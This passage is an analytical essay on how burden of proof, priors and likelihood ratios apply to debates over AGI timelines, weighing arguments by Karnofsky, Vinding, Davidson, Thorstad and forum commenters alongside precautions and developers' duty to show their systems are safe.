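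The obvious objection is that this century is one of many. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If our future is as long as our past, a randomly chosen century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million, and raising it to 15% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 2 million.

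Karnofsky replied that our century is plainly not a random one. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history, and the first programmable computers are less than a hundred years old. If people will launch a galactic civilization at some point in the next thousand centuries, each century has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being when it happens. Starting from that probability, reaching 15% takes a likelihood ratio of about 176, and reaching 30% takes about 428. He accepted that this was still a substantial burden.

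However, this burden falls on his claim about the century, and only partly on claims about AGI. One commenter complained that the essay conflated the two, since AI could cause a revolution as large as the industrial one in 2050 and something bigger could happen in 2300. Another commenter thought AI would speed things up so much that many of the later revolutions would also fall in this century. Either way, a doubter can't use the 1 in 10 million as the prior for AGI, because AGI doesn't have to arrive in the most important century.

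Karnofsky was also suspicious of any rule that would lead people living in the most important century to conclude that they weren't. That is a good reason not to dismiss the possibility on a tiny prior alone, but it doesn't justify raising the prior, because the same rule would give the right answer in every other century.

### Economic growth as a starting point

The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries. The kind of AI Karnofsky described might raise that to 100% a year or more. He said this steady record made it reasonable to doubt forecasts of such AI, especially those for 2036 or earlier.

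Over a longer period, though, growth has mostly sped up. If an economy took 1,000 years to double, then 500, then 250, and so on, all of its doublings would fit within 2,000 years. Extending such a trend therefore gives a date by which growth becomes explosive. One such projection, cited by Karnofsky, puts the date between 2043 and 2065. Its author warned readers to treat it loosely, because the underlying model doesn't fully allow for events as sudden as the industrial revolution.

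In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021), Magnus Vinding draws the opposite lesson from the same history. The world economy doubled three times between 1965 and 2021, but its growth rate fell from around 6% a year to around 3%. Before that, apart from brief fluctuations, the economy had always grown faster after three doublings. Vinding takes this as a sign that growth may already have peaked, and he made the same case in the comments under Karnofsky's essay. He also argued that each researcher now produces fewer new insights, so even a huge number of AI researchers might not bring explosive growth.

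Vinding put particular weight on hardware. Chips were improving more slowly, supercomputers had been growing more slowly for years, and he thought an explosion driven by AI would need an explosion in computing power too. This argument has held up less well than his argument about doublings, because companies can also get more computing power by buying more chips, as the AI boom has shown. But they can't keep multiplying their spending for long, so slower progress in chips could still matter later.

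Karnofsky replied that the growth models he relied on already allow for new ideas becoming harder to find. He conceded that if economic trends were all he knew, he would put a growth explosion this century at perhaps 5% to 10%, and that only his analysis of AI took him above 50%. That analysis therefore had to supply a likelihood ratio of at least 9 if he started at 10%, or 19 if he started at 5%. Vinding thought the trends created a "fairly high" burden of proof and Karnofsky denied that it was extremely high, so they were closer on this point than their conclusions suggest.

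These are priors for explosive growth, so someone who expects AGI to have only modest economic effects, as many economists do, can't use them as priors for AGI. Vinding adds a warning that applies to all such priors. People may have good reasons to prepare most carefully for explosive growth, but those reasons don't make it more likely.

### Counting investment twice

Several of these starting probabilities already reflect investment in AI. Part of Mathers's case for taking the possibility of AGI this century seriously was that companies were about to spend trillions of dollars on AI. Davidson's estimates rise when he counts researchers and computing power, both of which money buys. Someone who starts from one of these probabilities and then raises it because so much money is going into AI is counting the same fact twice.

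Davidson warned against counting AI's growth twice, a version of this mistake that is easy to miss. He picked 1/300 with the growth of an ordinary research field in mind, then adjusted for AI's faster growth. A person who picks 1/300 because AI attracts so much effort should stay with the calendar-year figure of 2.6%. Counting researchers instead roughly doubles the odds, to 5%, and doubling them again for the same growth in effort would give about 9%.

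Investment can count a second time, as a sign that investors know something, but only if what they know isn't already in the estimate. Davidson acknowledged that his model leaves out this kind of evidence. People tend to put more effort into research when earlier research has gone well, so rapid growth is itself some evidence of progress. Suppose someone starts at 5% and decides that AI's recent results are ten times more likely if AGI is near than if it isn't, which raises their estimate to 35%. Applying the boom's ratio of 1.6 as well would raise it to 46%, but if investors were only reacting to the same results, it should stay at 35%.

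## Who has to make the case, and how strong it must be

When fergusq told Mathers that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes a claim, he was stating a rule about who has to argue. That leaves open how likely the claim is. "Burden of proof" has at least four meanings in debates about AGI:

| Meaning | Who carries the burden | What follows if they don't meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A rule of debate | Whoever makes a claim | The other side doesn't have to answer it yet |
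| A legal rule | Whichever side the law names | The court finds for the other side |
| A null hypothesis in statistics | Researchers who want to report an effect | They can't report one |
| A low prior | Anyone who wants others to believe an unlikely claim | The claim stays unlikely |

Only with a low prior does failing to meet the burden leave you with a claim that is probably false.

The philosopher Douglas Walton's *Burden of Proof* (1988) separates two kinds of disagreement. In a dispute, each side defends its own claim, so both must give reasons. In a weaker kind of disagreement, one side makes a claim and the other only doubts it, so the doubter has nothing to prove. Someone who says "you haven't convinced me that AGI is near" is a doubter. But fergusq put the chance of superintelligence in any one decade at "way less than 1%", which is a claim of his own. His own rule therefore required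 him to give reasons, and he gave some, such as the abilities that current models lack.

Courts decide in advance who has to prove what, partly according to which mistakes are worse. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. Walton lists two lower standards that courts use in other cases, "clear and convincing evidence" and the "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not. In a criminal trial, a juror who is 80% sure of someone's guilt should usually vote to acquit, while still thinking the person probably did it.

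Courts need a threshold because they have to reach a verdict. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, point out that people in a discussion often want only to raise or lower each other's belief in a claim, and then it may not matter whether the belief passes any particular level. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) replies that parts of the legal model do carry over to ordinary argument. For the date of AGI, though, Hahn and Oaksford seem right. Someone who raises their probability of AGI by a given year from 2% to 5% has learned something, even if 5% is too low to "accept" the claim. Walton describes a Canadian television programme that judged debates this way. The audience voted before and after, and the side that gained more votes won, even if it was still unpopular.

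In statistics, the null hypothesis is a default assumption, such as that a drug has no effect. Researchers keep it until they get data that would be very surprising if it were true. Keeping it doesn't show that the drug has no effect, because the trial may have been too small to tell. Walton gives the example of an FBI investigation that finds no evidence that a man called Bob is a Soviet spy. If the investigation would have exposed nine spies out of ten, finding nothing makes the odds that Bob is a spy ten times lower. If it would have exposed only one in ten, the odds hardly change. So when someone says there is no evidence that AGI is near, we need to know what evidence we'd expect to have by now if it were.

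### Sliding from one meaning to another

In his comments under Chappell's post *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, Fergusq used several of these meanings in turn. He began with a low prior, and later added the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and the rule that the claimant has to argue. If his prior is right, his conclusion follows from Bayes' rule and he doesn't need the rule of debate. Nor can that rule correct a prior that is too low. A listener who starts at 5% and hears a bad argument for AGI should normally stay at about 5%, not drop to 0.1%.

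Mathers and fergusq might have argued less about the burden of proof if they had distinguished the duty to have reasons from the duty to give them. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* compares this to a visa, which a visitor always needs but has to show only when an official asks. When people care only about the truth, both sides have an equal duty to *have* reasons. Any evidence that raises the chance of AGI by ten points lowers the chance of no AGI by ten points, so the standard can't be stricter for one than for the other.

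One side can be expected to *give* reasons first just to save time. Nobody has to defend the claim that dinosaurs are extinct, but anyone who denies it should expect questions. Likewise, someone who thinks AGI is a century away may be entitled to let the other side speak first, as long as they have their own reasons to give when asked.

### Thorstad and extraordinary claims

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* gives the most careful version of the argument that the burden of proof falls on whoever makes the claim. He defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability, so the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence becomes a statement of Bayes' rule. He argues against the *singularity hypothesis*, the claim that AI able to improve itself will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants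 for the sake of argument that AI might reach roughly human level, so his paper can't be used directly against the claim that AGI is near.

The growth in question is extremely fast. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. If it merely doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Thorstad thinks such growth needs excellent evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect something slower:

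- Good ideas get harder to find, as fish do in a pond once people have caught the easy ones. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (after inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one.
- One slow step can hold up everything else. New chips need mines, factories and power stations, and even a brilliant AI couldn't build all of those a thousand times faster overnight.
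- Better hardware has bought only modest gains in ability. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad finds the arguments on the other side weak. The philosopher David Chalmers supports the idea that smarter designers make proportionally smarter machines by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

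The slogan adds nothing to these points. If "extraordinary" means "has a low prior", someone still has to show that the prior is low, which Thorstad does with his other reasons. A person who found none of them convincing could call the hypothesis extraordinary only because such growth is unusual.

Davidson and a co-author replied to critics such as Thorstad by dividing the hypothesis into a strong version and a weak one, arguing that the weak version is nearly as worrying and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* argues similarly. It accepts that the most extreme forms of rapid takeoff are highly improbable, but argues that self-improvement could credibly change AI's abilities quickly and in ways that matter for safety. This is a good answer to anyone who treats Thorstad's paper as a reason to stop worrying, but it concedes much of what he set out to show.

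Other defenders point out that progress can speed up even while ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, but also doubles the amount of research that AI does each month. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 9 and the one after that takes just under 7. The total stays below 48 months, no matter how many doublings follow. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the one before, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. So the fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't by itself rule out an explosion. We'd have to know how fast they get harder to find compared with how fast AI's research grows.

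That comparison is difficult because nobody knows how much a thousand copies of an AI researcher would contribute. Critics of Davidson's paper doubt that they would contribute as much as a thousand different people, since every copy has the same blind spots. His co-author answered that a company hiring a thousand more engineers would also get less from each new hire, because the best engineers would already work there.

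### Are current trends the default?

People who see accelerating growth as the normal pattern of history deny that the hypothesis is extraordinary. They think it continues a pattern thousands of years old, and that anyone who predicts a halt should explain why. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) think that most of the dispute over whether AGI will transform society is about how technology has changed in the past rather than about the technology itself.

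In an influential argument, the inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that every technology eventually stops improving, but thinks another always takes over and improves faster, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. If he's right, showing that today's language models will reach a limit isn't enough to show that AI as a whole will.

Predictions that extend accelerating trends far into the future have a poor record. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams predicted that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. A well-known model from 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth was accelerating at the time, but by 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

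Other trends have lasted much longer than doubters expected. In 1995, anyone predicting that chips would suddenly stop improving would have needed a good reason, even if it may have sounded bold to say that they would keep improving at the same rate for decades. But Thorstad cites an estimate that keeping up that rate took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Anyone who predicts that such a trend will continue is therefore also predicting that somebody will keep paying for the research.

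Laplace's sunrise rule gives a rough idea of how strongly we should presume that a trend will continue. If each year in which the trend holds counts as a sunrise, then after seven such years the rule gives it an 89% chance of lasting one more year, a 53% chance of lasting another seven and a 29% chance of lasting another twenty. This ignores everything we know about the particular trend, such as the limit that the size of an atom places on chips. But it suggests that someone who predicts a halt next year should have to explain why, and that over twenty years, someone who predicts no halt needs to justify that at least as much as someone who predicts one.

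Fisher and Severini also show that the burden depends on the strength of the claim. They call someone who thinks AI will inevitably transform society a "strong" believer, and someone who thinks it probably will a "weak" one. Strong believers have a formidable burden because they have to rule out every way progress might stall. Chappell, who asks readers to accept only a 1% chance, has to show only that nobody can rule out fast progress. By the same reasoning, a doubter who says "probably not this decade" has to prove far less than one who says "almost certainly not".

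### The argument over "extremely unlikely"

Bouchard made the strong kind of doubter's claim in October 2025, putting the chance of AGI by 2032 well below 0.1%, which Bouchard thought was less than the chance of the Green Party's Jill Stein winning the US presidency. Bouchard claimed to be more than 95% confident in this judgement, but supporting so low a figure takes much more confidence than 95%. If there were a 5% chance that Bouchard had misread the evidence and that AGI by 2032 was really 5% likely, the overall chance would be about 0.35% (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 5), several times Bouchard's limit.

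Most of Bouchard's reasons were about language models. Bouchard argued that their test scores came largely from memorising, that companies were running out of ways to make them larger, and that they had done little for productivity. One commenter agreed that language models would never become AGI but objected that AGI might come from some other kind of AI. Bouchard had addressed that possibility only by writing that a new approach was extremely unlikely to get from first idea to working AGI within seven years.

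The commenter asked what supported that claim, pointing out that modern language models had gone from a few papers that hardly anyone took seriously in 2018 to solving Olympiad problems seven years later. Bouchard replied that other advances had been slower. The main method for training neural networks dates from 1970, but its breakthrough in image recognition came only in 2012. Bouchard also cited Yann LeCun, who published his own research plan in 2022 and thought human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer. The commenter replied that the right idea might already be in an obscure paper published years ago.

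Neither set of examples proves much, since people can pick whichever technologies suit them. But Bouchard had more to prove than the commenter, who wanted to show only that seven years was possible and would not have objected to "less than 20%". Bouchard eventually described the estimate as an intuition, and added that nobody can predict the content of new science. But if the time a discovery will take is also unknowable, nobody can be sure it will be more than seven years.

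Very low estimates are also harder to defend because a doubter who puts the total chance of AGI below 0.1% has to keep every route to it below 0.1%. Suppose there's a 10% chance that someone has already had the right idea and, if so, a 5% chance that researchers will turn it into AGI by 2032. The chance of AGI by this route alone is then 0.5%. Bouchard could reject both numbers, but would then need reasons for lower ones.

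The same demand applies to people who think AGI is close. Suppose that in 2021 someone gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, and that they now give it 50%. Their odds against it have gone from at least 4 to 1 to even, so they must have seen evidence at least four times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. They should be able to say what that evidence was. Some people with long timelines complain that when they ask, they hear about impressive models but not why those models rule out most of the slower possibilities.

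Bouchard said in advance that to count as having an original idea, a language model would have to read the mathematical literature when told to and come up with new proofs. A year later, AI had solved hundreds of open problems. Bouchard had listed the lack of such discoveries among the signs that AGI was far off, so Bouchard's estimate of the chance that AGI is near should now be higher, though these results alone don't mean it is close.

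### Deciding what to do

People can agree that AGI is unlikely soon and still disagree about whether to prepare for it. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* describes a man who wants to clean some gutters and has only a borrowed ladder. He shouldn't climb it without good evidence that it's safe, but he can stay on the ground without evidence, or even a belief, that the ladder is unsafe. The burden of proof is uneven because a fall would be much worse than dirty gutters.

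Two decisions can therefore require different standards of proof even when they depend on the same forecast. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will keep improving at its present pace for ten years. They might refuse to put their savings into AI shares without better evidence that the trend will continue, and also refuse to ignore the dangers of AGI without better evidence that the trend will stop. Both choices are consistent with the 30% estimate because the consequences of being wrong differ.

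Chappell's argument is about acting in this sense. He says that if there is even a 1% chance that within a decade we will develop a technology we can't be confident of surviving, we urgently need research and precautions. He doesn't specify which precautions, and this matters because the probability needed to justify a precaution depends on its drawbacks and how well it works.

Suppose that AGI, if it comes within ten years, has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. The figures below are invented, and the last column gives the chance of AGI at which each precaution breaks even:

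| Precaution | Cost | Share of disasters it prevents | Chance of AGI needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small research programme | $1 billion | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| Large research programme | $10 billion | 1 in 100 | 10% |
| Large programme that works better | $10 billion | 1 in 10 | 1% |
| Long pause in AI development | $1 trillion | 1 in 2 | 20% |

On these numbers, Chappell's 1% justifies some research but not a long pause. Someone who thinks the disaster would be human extinction will value preventing it at far more than $100 trillion, which lowers every percentage in the last column.

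Fergusq mainly objected that no precaution would work. He argued that nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist, and that governments don't know what to regulate. They could ban AI research, but they'd have no way to learn when it was safe to lift the ban. Thorstad has a related worry about more distant threats. Safety methods designed for the expert systems of the 1980s would be largely useless for today's AI, and today's methods may be just as useless for whatever comes next. These are strong objections to spending heavily now on precautions against AGI that is fifty years off. They are weaker against Chappell's argument, because AGI that arrived within five years would probably have a lot in common with today's models, which researchers can study.

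He also said that AI risk isn't neglected, since companies, universities and some governments already work on it. Effective altruists look for the causes where an extra dollar does the most good, and a cause that already gets this much attention may not be one of them. Mathers accepted that he didn't know whether effective altruists should fund AI safety, and said that he gives his own money to animal welfare. But he thought that society should spend something on the risk of AGI within ten years. These views are compatible, because a cause can deserve some of society's money without being the best use of an extra dollar.

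Precautions can do harm too. Fisher and Severini argue that believing in AGI's transformative power pressures companies and countries to build it first. If so, warnings that AGI is close might speed its arrival and make its developers less careful.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

If the stakes are high enough, arguments like Chappell's can seem to justify acting on almost any claim, however improbable. The classic case is Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal reward is a reason to believe in God. Bouchard asked whether people who accept Chappell's reasoning should also give Hinduism more than a 1% chance of being true, since its stakes are also enormous. Karnofsky admits that people throughout history have thought their own cause hugely important, and that most of them must have been wrong. He thinks the test is whether the arguments for his are better.

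A 1% chance isn't tiny by everyday standards. People move a heater away from the curtains without believing it will probably burn the house down. The objection has more force against much smaller probabilities, such as the one-in-ten-million chance of human extinction over the next ten years that a commenter under Chappell's post gave. With eight billion people alive, that chance amounts to 800 expected deaths. If AGI had a 1% chance of arriving and then a 10% chance of killing everyone, the figure would be eight million.

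The commenter chose the lower figure because he knew of no quantitative modelling that supported a higher one. But the lack of such modelling isn't evidence for one in ten million in particular, and a figure that low needs support as much as 1% does.

The stakes may also be smaller than they look. Mathers mentioned an argument, which he connected with Thorstad, that preventing one catastrophe is worth less if another is likely to follow. If humanity had a 20% chance of dying out in every century, it could expect to last only about five more centuries. Saving it from AI would then protect a few centuries rather than billions of years, though it would still protect everyone alive today.

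### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a harder version of this problem because they may have to act before good evidence exists. The International AI Safety Report, by Yoshua Bengio and many other experts, calls this an "evidence dilemma". In the passages that fergusq quotes, it warns that early measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make the danger impossible to reduce.

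Fergusq took this as an admission that the evidence is weak, and complained that phrases like "impending risk" make the problem sound more urgent than the facts justify. He's right that a dilemma about evidence isn't evidence that AGI is near, so someone who puts the chance of AGI this decade at 0.1% shouldn't raise that figure just because finding out late would be awkward. But the dilemma is about when to act, and we can face it even if the chance of AGI arriving soon is quite low.

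The commenter who challenged Bouchard explained that waiting is risky because we don't know how long preparing for AGI will take or how long we have. People who plan to start when AGI looks imminent are assuming that they will still have time to finish. Bouchard replied, fairly, that the original post was only about when AGI would arrive, and that how early to prepare was a separate question.

The dilemma is less severe for measures that are fairly cheap and produce the missing evidence, such as testing new models and requiring companies to report accidents. Governments can also decide now what they will do if tests show a specified danger, so that they pay for stricter measures only if they need them. The dilemma is most severe for measures that cost a lot and take years to work, such as an international agreement to limit AI development. If negotiating one takes five years and clear warning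 signs appear two years before AGI, a government that waits for the signs will get its agreement three years after AGI arrives.

### Showing that a system is safe

A company that wants to release a powerful AI system has a different burden of proof from someone who predicts AGI. In a variant of the ladder example, an insurer lets the man climb only if the ladder passes a particular test. If the ladder isn't tested, he may still reasonably believe that it is safe, but he isn't allowed to climb it. A safety rule for AI could work the same way. The developer would have to produce evidence that its system is safe, even if regulators didn't already believe it was dangerous.

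There are good reasons to put this burden on the developer. It gains from the release, while other people bear much of the risk. It can also meet the burden more easily than anyone else, because it has the model, the test results and the staff who built it. An outsider asked to prove that the system is dangerous would need the same resources, which outsiders usually lack.

The more harm a system could do, the stronger the evidence that it is safe should be. Nobody can prove that a chatbot will never give dangerous advice, and a regulator who demanded such proof would in effect ban chatbots. It would be reasonable to demand much stronger evidence for a system that could break into a power grid.

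The developer's burden of proof doesn't depend on when AGI will arrive. Even if AGI is fifty years away, a company still has to show that the system it is releasing this year won't cause serious harm, so the lack of proof that AGI is near doesn't excuse skipping the safety tests. We also can't infer much about when AGI will arrive from a company's failure to show that its system is safe, since an unsafe system can be nowhere near AGI.
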